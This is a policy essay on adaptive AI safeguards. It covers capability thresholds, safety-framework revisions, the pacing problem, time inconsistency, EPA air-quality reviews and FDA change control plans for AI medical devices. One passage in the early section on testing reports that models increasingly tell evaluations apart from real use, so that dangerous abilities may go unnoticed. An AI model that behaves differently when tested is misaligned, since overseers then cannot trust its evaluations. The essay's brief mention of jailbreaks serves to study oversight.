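# Adaptive AI safeguards: pairing technical controls with rules that can be revised as capabilities grow

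## What adaptive safeguards are and why they pair controls with policy

An adaptive safeguard is a technical control on an AI system joined to a policy for when and how that control must change. The control can be anything developers build into or around the system to prevent harm, such as a filter, a limit on who gets access, monitoring of use, or protection of the model's files against theft. The policy consists of the rules, roles and review procedures for deciding which controls to require and who may change them. Both companies and governments have such arrangements. Interest in them comes from the fact that AI models gain abilities faster than most institutions rewrite their rules.

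Many AI products use a simple control, a filter that runs requests and answers through a classifier. The classifier is a separate and usually smaller model that flags or blocks harmful content, such as instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. A simple example of a policy is an if-then commitment, such as a company's promise to apply a stated set of stronger safeguards if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. Companies usually publish such promises in a frontier safety framework, a document on how they assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

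### How developers train, test and release a model

General-purpose AI models, which can write, code and answer questions across many fields, are built in overlapping stages. Developers collect and clean a very large dataset, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines that model, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. The developer then builds the model into a product, usually adding any filter at this stage. After releasing it, the developer keeps monitoring and updating it.

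A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing, such as help with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to break the safeguards, for instance with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it should refuse. Developers compare the results with their thresholds to decide whether to release the model and under what controls. Some laws use a cruder measure, a compute threshold, which is based on the number of operations used in training and requires no test of the finished model.

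Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

A company can release a model in two broad ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it change the filter later. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the model. Users can also strip out an open-weight model's safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring.

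A control needs a policy that sets out when it must be retested and who may change it. Suppose a company installs a good filter but writes no rules for it. The company's next model is more capable in biology, but nobody is required to retest the filter against it. Biology students complain about refusals, so an engineer lowers the filter's sensitivity, and no rule establishes whether the engineer had the authority to do that or to switch the filter off.

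A policy fails if the company has no technical control to enforce it. A framework may require tighter filtering once a model crosses a threshold, but if the company has already published the weights, it cannot impose that filtering on the copies people have downloaded. Similarly, a company cannot keep a promise to restrict access if it cannot verify who its users are.

Several developers combined technical controls with policy in 2025, when they released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of how well such measures work in practice is limited, partly because of a lack of incident reporting.

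### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Policy usually changes more slowly than technical controls. Scholars of regulation use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of a technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

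The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, for example, in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act was approved in March 2024. Reuel and Undheim (2024) explain in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that models of the kind behind ChatGPT took off in between and did not fit the draft's risk tiers, because a general model only makes applications possible and need not cause direct harm itself. Negotiators had to add a clause for these models, which they could do only because the talks were still running. Reuel and Undheim argue that if the models had arrived after the law passed, it might have been largely ineffective against them.

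*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, draws on discussions with experts and describes two lags besides slow legislation. Safety research trails capabilities research, and technical standards take too long to develop. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, pointed to a well-regarded international standard on AI risk management that took four to five years. The scientists who report on AI to governments had planned one International AI Safety Report a year, but in 2025 they added shorter updates in October and November because the field was evolving too quickly for a single annual edition, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

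David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why it is not enough for regulators to act sooner. In a technology's early stages, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A law-review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that the effects appear only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life, and that this embedding also makes the technology expensive to change.

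Policymakers face much the same bind, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Open-weight release is an extreme case because the developer can no longer change the copies once the model is published.

Collingridge proposed an answer to his dilemma, though discussions of his work often leave it out. He wanted decisions that people can correct once they discover a mistake, and he wanted several technical options kept open so that nobody depends on just one. Genus and Stirling list other strategies of his that get less attention, including making a technology's performance less sensitive to error and managing how entrenched it becomes. An adaptive safeguard applies this advice to the protective measure itself, starting with a control that fits present knowledge and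 making it easy to change later. Regulators in older fields sometimes plan for correction from the start, an approach known as planned adaptation. US air-quality standards, for example, have scheduled reviews.

### The update cycle and its delay

An update to a safeguard has five steps:

1. Trigger: something starts a review, such as a date in the calendar, a test result, an incident or the arrival of a new model.
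2. Evidence: evaluators and red teams find out what the model can do and how well the present control holds.
3. Decision: whoever has the authority chooses to tighten the control, loosen it or leave it alone.
4. Change: engineers build the new version and put it into use.
5. Check: someone tests whether the new version works, preferably someone who did not build it. A bad result triggers another round.

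For safety, the time that counts is the gap between the day a model first has a dangerous ability and the day an adequate safeguard is running. It is a sum:

delay = time to detect the capability + time to decide + time to build and deploy the safeguard

Suppose a developer releases a new model on the first of January, April, July and October, and a committee reviews the safeguards every 1 January. Evaluators need one month after a release to discover a new dangerous ability. Engineers need two months to build and deploy a stronger filter, and they start only after the committee has decided. The table shows what happens depending on which of the year's four models first has the ability.

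| Release date (invented) | Time to detect | Wait for yearly review | Time to build and deploy | Total delay | Further models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 month | 11 months | 2 months | 14 months | 4 |
| 1 April | 1 month | 8 months | 2 months | 11 months | 3 |
| 1 July | 1 month | 5 months | 2 months | 8 months | 2 |
| 1 October | 1 month | 2 months | 2 months | 5 months | 1 |

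The average delay is nine and a half months, of which six and a half are spent waiting for a meeting. If the committee met on every release date instead, the wait would fall to two months and the total to five. Meeting more often than that would help little. Even if the committee decided on the day the evaluators reported, the delay would still be three months, which is exactly long enough for the next model to come out. To shorten it further, the developer has to test before release and have the stronger filter ready before anyone needs it. An if-then commitment helps reduce the wait for a meeting, since the company has in principle already made the decision and only has to notice that the condition holds.

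Several proposals amount to ways of shrinking this sum. Reuel and Undheim make the general case for what they call adaptive governance, an idea they take from environmental management. Traditional governance in their account is slow and static and involves few actors, whereas the adaptive kind is fast and dynamic and involves many. They propose committees inside government, with permanent officials and invited outside experts, and a passage in the original law that gives the committees' recommendations a shorter route to legal force. They also suggest fixed rounds of revision, written in from the start. Flexible does not mean voluntary here: they want binding minimum standards at every point, with the content open to improvement. (They also fault the EU AI Act for having no way to update its compute threshold. That is a mistake, as the European Commission can change it by delegated act, without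 a new legislative process.)

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a similar arrangement for ministries, courts and agencies. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents should automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension, and the whole arrangement should be reviewed every quarter or half-year.

Nobody has yet shown that these designs work for AI. Xavier acknowledges that the model has not been tested empirically. The successes that Reuel and Undheim cite come from other fields, mainly public health during COVID-19 and climate policy.

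Reuel and Undheim acknowledge four drawbacks of revising rules rapidly. It can leave gaps in oversight and crowd out careful analysis, it makes it hard for businesses to plan, and it risks regulatory capture, where the industry bends the process to its own interests. They propose practical remedies for most of these, such as third-party review boards, scheduled periods of in-depth study, and published timetables with transition periods. For capture, they offer little beyond public money for independent experts. Capture seems to me to need stronger remedies than the others, because it is most likely where one organisation both writes the rule and pays to comply with it, as every AI developer with a safety framework does.

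### Whether a rule binds if its author can revise it

The main objection to adaptive safeguards is that a company that can revise its own rules may follow them only while they are easy to follow. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep until such a model exists. By then the company has paid for the training, a rival may be about to release something similar, and the company can still edit its promise.

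Economists have a precise version of this worry, which they call time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-informed, well-meaning policymaker who always takes the best action for the current situation can end up with worse results than one who follows a fixed rule. Suppose a government doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, and announces that it will build no dams there. People know that dams will be the sensible choice once the houses are standing, so they build the houses anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

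The algebra is short. The policymaker chooses π₁ now and π₂ later, the public chooses x₁ now and x₂ later, and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) measures how well things turn out for society. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ that people expect. When the later date arrives x₁ is history, and a policymaker with discretion picks the π₂ that maximises S while treating x₁ as fixed. The best plan made at the outset would also have counted this term:

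(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The left factor is how the later policy affects what people do beforehand, and the right factor is what that earlier behaviour is worth to society. A policymaker using discretion ignores the product of the two. This does no damage only if the product is zero, either because nobody's early behaviour depends on the policy they expect or because that behaviour does not matter to society.

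Kydland and Prescott wrote about governments, so applying their argument to AI companies takes some care. The counterpart of building on the flood plain is whatever others do in reliance on a company's promise. A legislature might hold off on a statute because companies have committed to safeguards, or a rival might match the commitment. If they expect the company to soften the threshold as soon as a model reaches it, they will discount the promise today, and it will have little effect on what they do. Unlike the benevolent planner in Kydland and Prescott's model, a company also has its own revenue to think about, which makes the problem worse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety, which puts steady pressure on companies to weaken their voluntary commitments.

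There is some evidence that safety commitments erode as developers revise them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced each commitment in developers' safety frameworks from one version to the next. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64 percent of material changes on a strict reading, or 30 percent on a lenient reading that gives credit for naming the general area of a change.

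I would not rely too heavily on the 75 percent. It excludes 173 new commitments, and including them brings weakenings to a little under half of all changes. Language models checked the coding, with no second human coder, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Some loosening may even be appropriate adaptation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that a company may have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated, but points out that without a change log outsiders can hardly tell such learning from a retreat.

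Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and a slow process for changing them except in emergencies. As one option, they suggest a two-year delay before new rules take effect. That delay would span eight models in the invented example above.

A rule that nobody can change in time may become useless or harmful. For example, developers now make models more capable by letting them use more computing power while answering, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine thresholds that count only the computing power used in training. A fixed rule based on such a threshold could miss dangerous models while still burdening harmless ones. Buol and Vaughan (2003) make the same point about floods in *Rules vs. Discretion*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A strict rule against bailouts would deny help even to people whose river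 had hardly ever flooded before. They think discretion can serve the public better when the future is uncertain and people believe policymakers' announcements, for example because the policymakers are politically independent or have a record of keeping their word.

A rule can set different responses to different circumstances in advance, so the choice is less stark than it sounds. Buol and Vaughan give the example of failing banks. Suppose supervisors announce that they will close any bank whose capital, the owners' stake, falls below 5 percent of its assets. Closing a bank is expensive, so when one drops below the line, supervisors with full discretion may let it stay open. Bankers who expect this let their capital run down. Since 1991, US law has therefore given supervisors discretion while a bank's capital stays above set thresholds and required specific action once it falls below them.

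An if-then commitment has the same form and can adapt without anyone rewriting it. But unlike bank supervisors, who cannot amend the statute that binds them, an AI company can amend its own framework, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy before its models reached the higher thresholds. Much therefore depends on how hard it is to tighten or loosen the rules. A procedure that makes tightening quick and loosening slow would partly meet both arguments, though it would also keep an overcautious filter in place for longer than necessary.

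When a company or government describes a safeguard as adaptive, readers need to know what triggered the change, how quickly it came, whether it raised or lowered protection, and who could check it besides the people who made it. The trigger might be a scheduled date, a test result, an incident, or pressure from competitors. The delay should be counted from the day the capability existed, not from the day people first met to discuss it.

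## US air-quality standards: rules with a scheduled review

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched US regulation for examples of planned adaptation. They used the term for cases where the government has committed in advance to re-examine an existing rule from scratch and someone makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for the review.

They started with 32 federal initiatives, most of them in environment, health and safety. They dropped over half, either because they could not confirm that the initiative had ever run or because it had made no substantive change to any rule. Six of those dropped were official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any agency had kept one. A few other initiatives had changed rules without collecting new evidence. Several had collected evidence that led to no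 rule change. In one of these, a highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

Five programmes were left, covering air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. McCray and colleagues thought the air-quality programme was probably the most fully developed. It is also old enough to show what happens to a scheduled review over several decades and changes of government.

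### How the five-year review works

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits, called national ambient air quality standards, for six common pollutants in outdoor air. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make EPA complete a "thorough review" of every limit by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The main limits must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and EPA may not weigh the cost of meeting them. EPA (2024) divides the work into planning, assessment and decision. In more detail, a review goes like this:

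1. EPA asks scientists and the public for new information, then publishes a plan with a schedule and the main scientific questions.
2. EPA staff summarise the research on the pollutant, estimate people's exposure and the risk to their health, and set out policy options.
3. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of seven outside experts, checks the science and recommends whether to change the limit. Its advice is due about a year before EPA's own deadline.
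4. EPA publishes a proposal and takes public comments. If the proposal departs from the committee's advice in any important respect, EPA must explain why.
5. The EPA Administrator, whom the president appoints, decides whether to keep the limit or change it.
6. After a change, EPA identifies the areas that exceed the new limit, and the states concerned must plan how to bring pollution down.

If EPA misses a deadline, outside groups can ask a federal court to order the agency to act by a certain date. Anyone unhappy with EPA's decision can challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The judges defer heavily to EPA on the science and mainly ask whether the agency considered the right factors and explained its reasoning.

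The Clean Air Act requires a review every five years, the committee and the public procedure, but leaves most other details to the Administrator's discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020).

### Lead: a tenfold cut after thirty years

EPA first limited lead in outdoor air in October 1978, at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over a calendar quarter. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2008) describes what followed. The agency began a review in the mid-1980s, published scientific assessments in 1986 and 1990, and analysed exposure and health risks. In 1990 its staff offered options ranging from keeping the limit at 1.5 to lowering it to 0.5. EPA proposed no change. It focused on sources of lead other than air, which it judged a more widespread danger, and on getting more areas to meet the existing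 limit.

The next review began on 9 November 2004, after five statutory deadlines had passed. EPA's *Lead (Pb) Air Quality Standards* lists a September 2005 court order that set the review's schedule. EPA released a first draft of the scientific assessment that December. The advisory committee discussed it in early 2006 and a second draft in June, and EPA issued the final version on 30 September. A pilot study of exposure and risk followed in December 2006 and a full study in July 2007, and the committee held a meeting on each. The court issued a further order, on the staff's policy paper, in August 2007, and in 2008 it twice gave EPA more time for the final decision.

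EPA adopted the new standard in October 2008, setting the limit at 0.15, a tenth of the old one and less than a third of the lowest option from 1990. EPA's main concern was damage to children's nervous systems, including effects on thinking and behaviour.

The agency also began averaging over any three consecutive months instead of calendar quarters, which made the standard stricter still. Suppose the air near a hypothetical smelter contains 0.20 micrograms in February, March and April and 0.05 in every other month. The average is 0.15 for the first quarter and 0.10 for the second, so the site would meet the new limit under the old way of averaging. But it fails under the new way, because the average from February to April is 0.20.

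A court upheld the lead standard in May 2010, and EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Lead (Pb)* records a decision in September 2016 to keep it unchanged.

EPA's staff still listed the old limit among the options in 1990, so it would be too harsh to count all thirty years as delay. But the lead history in EPA's 2008 rule mentions no review of the limit between the early 1990s and 2004, and the duty to review every five years was meant to prevent such gaps. The last review took just under four years once it began.

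### Fine particles: reversals in 2024 and 2025

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are up to 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Early policy targeted visible black smoke. As studies showed that smaller particles were more strongly associated with harm, EPA shifted the standard to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues doubt that EPA would have made these changes as readily without the mandatory reviews.

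Congress also gave EPA more money for particle research than the agency had requested, and the National Academy of Sciences helped steer a ten-year programme aimed at the coming reviews. The research mattered because the estimated benefits of controlling particles were so large. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean-air rules produce about three-quarters of the benefits of all US regulation, and that particle controls produce about 90 percent of those, or roughly two-thirds of the total. The uncertainty in these estimates is very large.

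Reviews of the same pollutant also show how much the outcome can depend on who is in charge. In December 2020, under President Trump, EPA kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Some members of the advisory committee had stressed the uncertainty in the studies linking particles to death and serious illness, while others had pointed to harm in places where particle levels were already below 12. The Administrator noted that the limit was below 13.5, the average pollution level across the main studies.

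EPA began reconsidering the limit in June 2021, under President Biden, and added newer research to its assessment. This time the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members wanted a limit between 8 and 10, and the rest wanted one between 10 and 11. The new Administrator used the key study with the lowest average pollution, 9.3, as the benchmark, and in February 2024 set the limit just below that average, at 9.

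Politics does not explain all of this, because some of the new studies used better statistical methods. Most of the committee's members had changed, but one of the two who sat on both panels had supported a limit of 12 the first time and later judged it inadequate. Still, whether to measure the limit against the average study or the lowest one is a judgement about how much caution people are owed, and that judgement changed with the Administrator.

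After Trump returned to office, EPA changed its position again. In November 2025 it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own 2024 rule, arguing that it should have considered costs and done a thorough review before revising the limit ahead of schedule. The court rejected both arguments on 26 June 2026 in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges called the five-year review duty an "action-forcing device" and held that EPA may also revise a limit early, after a narrower review. They also held that EPA may not consider costs at any stage.

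The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* points out that EPA had been trying to remove the limit without the public procedure for changing it. The ruling prevents that, but EPA can still revise the limit. Brittany Pemberton, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), noted that the present EPA can now also do so before the scheduled review. It would still have to publish a proposal, take comments and give health-based reasons.

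The 2024 limit is in force, but the planning it requires has hardly begun. EPA missed its deadline of 7 February 2026 for deciding which areas exceed the limit. More than a dozen health and environmental groups sued in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Fails to Identify Areas With Dangerous Pollution, Suit Says* (2026). In July a federal court in California ordered EPA to finish by 6 February 2027, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. That will be three years after the revision, and states must then draw up their plans. EPA's estimate of up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths by 2032, reported in *PM2.5 Standards Mark Biden Air Quality Win* (Jones, 2026), is therefore still only a projection. The limit could also still be struck down, because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, other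 business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### Whether separate fact-finding and court deadlines make reviews work

Some scheduled reviews may work because different people establish the facts and make the decision, and because a court can enforce the deadline. McCray and colleagues support the first reason, writing that in all five programmes the people who assess the evidence work at some distance from those who change the rule. They also found that the push for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies, as when Congress imposed the air-quality reviews on EPA. McCray and colleagues do not name court-enforced deadlines as a shared feature, and most of the five programmes have run without them.

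| Programme | Who assesses the evidence | What starts a review | Record up to 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | EPA scientists and the advisory committee | A five-year legal deadline, sometimes a lawsuit | Often late; some limits tightened, some relaxed |
| Aviation safety | National Transportation Safety Board | An accident or a near miss | Authorities adopted over 80 percent of the board's recommendations for all transport |
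| Drug safety | Food and Drug Administration, from reports of side effects | A suspected side effect | Weak, because doctors had little incentive to report |
| Human nutrition | National Academies panels | Sponsors agree to pay | Once about every five years, later irregular |
| Animal nutrition | National Academies panels | Sponsors agree to pay | Repeated updates, later only when sponsors could be found |

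Aviation safety has a strong record without fixed review dates because a plane crash is sudden and public, and prompts an investigation. Lead and fine particles do their damage slowly, so without a fixed date, a review of the standards can be put off for years. Independent experts can evidently do good work and still be consulted too rarely. The nutrition panels kept their independence, but their reviews became irregular after they lost steady funding.

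The history of the lead standard fits this reading. EPA had both an outside committee and a legal deadline from the early 1980s, yet the limit stayed at 1.5. A court first set a schedule for the review in 2005, and EPA cut the limit tenfold within about three years. This is only one case, and EPA had opened the review ten months before the order, so the order better explains why EPA finished the review than why it started. However, McCray and colleagues report that EPA began several of its air-quality reviews only after lawsuits and court orders.

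Courts can only partly ensure that the standards stay current. If someone sues, a judge can order EPA to decide by a certain date, but EPA is allowed to decide on no change. A court can also leave a dispute unresolved. The D.C. Circuit put the challenge to the 2020 particle decision on hold in 2021 and had still not decided it in June 2026.

The case for separate fact-finding is also weaker than it first appears. McCray and colleagues did not test whether programmes without it do worse. Their account of drug safety fits the pattern poorly, because one reform they describe was meant to stop the office that approves new drugs from leading the later reviews alone. The best support comes from aviation, where the accident board belonged to the Department of Transportation until 1975. Congress made it independent that year, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s and critics charged that the manufacturer,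 the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the board's advice.

The air-quality committee has less protection. The EPA Administrator, whom the committee advises, appoints its members (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The Administrator must explain any departure from the committee's recommendations, which makes a reversal visible and gives a court an explanation to examine, but a new Administrator can also change the committee's members.

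Agencies have understandable reasons to dislike scheduled reviews. Companies may ask why they should pay to comply with a rule that EPA might soon relax. Re-examining old rules takes staff and money away from writing new ones, and an agency that changes its mind can look as though it gave in to pressure. McCray and colleagues found that no agency had enthusiastically promoted such reviews for itself. This is a reason to be cautious about AI companies, which write their own safety frameworks and usually decide when to review them.

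Revising a standard can also be slow. The early revision of the particle limit took two years and eight months from announcement to decision. That may be tolerable for a pollutant, because a given dose does much the same harm to the lungs while researchers learn more about it, but an AI developer can release several more capable models in that time. Scheduled reviews in AI laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 can update companies' legal duties, but they are too slow for deciding when to replace a filter.

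## AI medical devices: changes approved before they are made

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. It can approve certain changes to an AI device in advance, together with the tests each new version must pass, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without asking again. The FDA calls the document describing these changes and tests a predetermined change control plan. The plan works much like an if-then commitment, except that a regulator must approve the terms and any revisions to them.

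### Why a better model could mean another review

FDA authorises a particular version of a device. Many manufacturers use the 510(k) route, showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. On any route, the manufacturer must generally go back to FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

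That rule suits a hip implant better than an AI model. Developers can often improve a model that reads X-rays by retraining it on more X-rays, but retraining can change its answer for any patient, including patients whose X-rays it used to read correctly. A manufacturer that retrained its model every three months might therefore need four reviews a year. It could avoid these reviews by leaving the model unchanged, even as hospitals bought new scanners and began treating different patients.

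Few manufacturers seem to have retrained their models in the early years. FDA had approved over 500 submissions for AI devices by 2022, but *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), a study of updates to such devices, identified only six with a retrained model. The burden of a new review may be one reason, though some manufacturers may have lacked new data or seen no need to retrain.

FDA proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. It authorised the first as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the practice an explicit legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has approved or cleared. FDA may also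 set performance requirements for the changes.

In December 2024, more than five years after the discussion paper, FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The current version, issued in 2025 under the same title, recommends the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can lose the right to sell the device.

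### The three parts of a plan

The FDA illustrates the process with a hypothetical intensive care monitor. Its software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each intended change and the reason for it. Here the change is to retrain the model on more patient data. FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on the same kind of signal, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the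 same version.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It can name triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or data drift. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and developers should have no access to them. The protocol also sets the pass mark in advance. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

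For the monitor, the pass mark has two conditions. False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the monitor detects, must stay within a set margin of the original:

lower confidence limit for new sensitivity > original sensitivity − margin

FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90 percent and the margin is 3 points. In the test, the retrained model detects 890 of 1,000 emergencies, or 89 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 87.1 to 90.9 percent, assuming the original 90 percent is exact. The lower end is above 87 percent, so the model passes. If it had detected 178 of 200 emergencies, again 89 percent, the interval would start at about 84.7 percent, and the model would fail because a test that small cannot rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

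FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If each version were compared only with the one before it, small losses could add up. Five updates that each lowered sensitivity by 2 points would take it from 90 to 80 percent without any of them breaching the 3-point margin. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because the total loss would be 4 points.

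The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together. Suppose one change lets the monitor accept a new brand of oxygen sensor, and another retrains the model on readings from the old brand. Each change could pass its own test, but the retrained model could still misread the new sensor.

A manufacturer that wants to lower the pass mark in its plan generally has to send the revised plan to FDA in a new submission. This partly solves the time-inconsistency problem, because the company cannot lower the pass mark by itself after a version has failed. Congress also limited how far standards can fall from one product to the next. A manufacturer that claims a new device is equivalent to an older one with a plan must compare it with the version of the older device that FDA reviewed, unless FDA has since cleared the changed version.

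The plan mainly shortens the decision step in the update cycle. It takes as long as before to find out that the model needs an update, retrain it and test it.

### Fibresolve and the limits on its updates

Fibresolve is software for non-invasively diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to its diagnostic model under that plan.

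The plan specified the types of change allowed and a protocol for making them. Under the protocol, the developers had to retrain and tune the model on one group of patients and test it on another, with no patient in both. The new version then had to stay within two limits:

- Across all patients, its sensitivity and specificity had to meet the same statistical endpoints as the original device. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears.
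- Within subgroups of patients, it had to be no worse than the previous version, as judged by a non-inferiority test.

The manufacturer could release a new version without a new submission if it met both limits. The fixed endpoints guard against a gradual overall decline. The subgroup limit gives less protection over many updates, because the version used for comparison changes each time. Both limits are minimums, so a new version could meet them without being better than the old one.

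### Uptake and evidence of safety

Of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 percent) had a plan for pre-approved changes, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, and the manufacturers came from nine countries. The share may have risen since, because FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024. But most AI devices were authorised before then. Medical Device Network reported 1,250 authorised devices during 2025, only 141 of them from that year.

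In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

None of this shows that updated devices are safe. A manufacturer may hold a plan and never use it, so the 28 plans are not a count of updates made. Fibresolve is useful evidence that a manufacturer can take an update through the process. But a test on a locked set of cases cannot show whether doctors made better decisions with the new version or whether their patients did better.

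Outsiders have little information about the changes a manufacturer makes. The manufacturer records each one in its own quality system. If it later applies to FDA for something else, it should summarise the changes, but FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. FDA does recommend that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, without trade secrets.

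Of the 168 public summaries from 2024, only 77 gave any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 covered race or ethnicity. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether the manufacturer tested the original device on people like those who now use it, or judge how much anyone could learn about those groups by comparing the old and new versions.

The process also lacks some of the separation between fact-finding and decision-making that McCray and colleagues found in older fields. FDA approves the test, but the manufacturer collects the data, runs the test and determines whether the device passed. The manufacturer could try many versions and release one that scored well by luck. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the manufacturer tests 20 such models independently. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.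 In its guidance, FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this bias when they reuse test data, but the method depends on the plan.

### Unforeseen changes and generative AI

A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. In another version of FDA's example, the manufacturer retrains its monitor and discovers that the model can now predict instability before it begins. This might help patients more than reducing false alarms would, but the plan contains no test for it. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim that the device predicts instability. By law, changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and FDA considers most changes to the stated indications too hard to assess in advance.

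Generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests, makes it much harder to list changes ahead of time. In September 2026, no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls change control plans the standout innovation in FDA's rules for AI devices, but suggests that the lack of authorised generative devices may mean FDA has no adequate way to evaluate them.

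FDA held advisory committee meetings on generative AI-enabled medical devices in November 2024 and November 2025. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to seek views without proposing policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices can change through their models, prompts, guardrails or methods of retrieving information. FDA is considering controls ranging from records in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before a change. It lists change control plans as one option for changes that manufacturers can anticipate.

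Many generative devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. If that company changes the model, a device that uses it to give medical advice could behave differently even though the device's manufacturer changed nothing, and the manufacturer may not know. Covington notes that FDA would still expect the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device. FDA asks whether contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates. A contract that let the manufacturer keep the old model until it had tested the new one would make the change easier to plan for.

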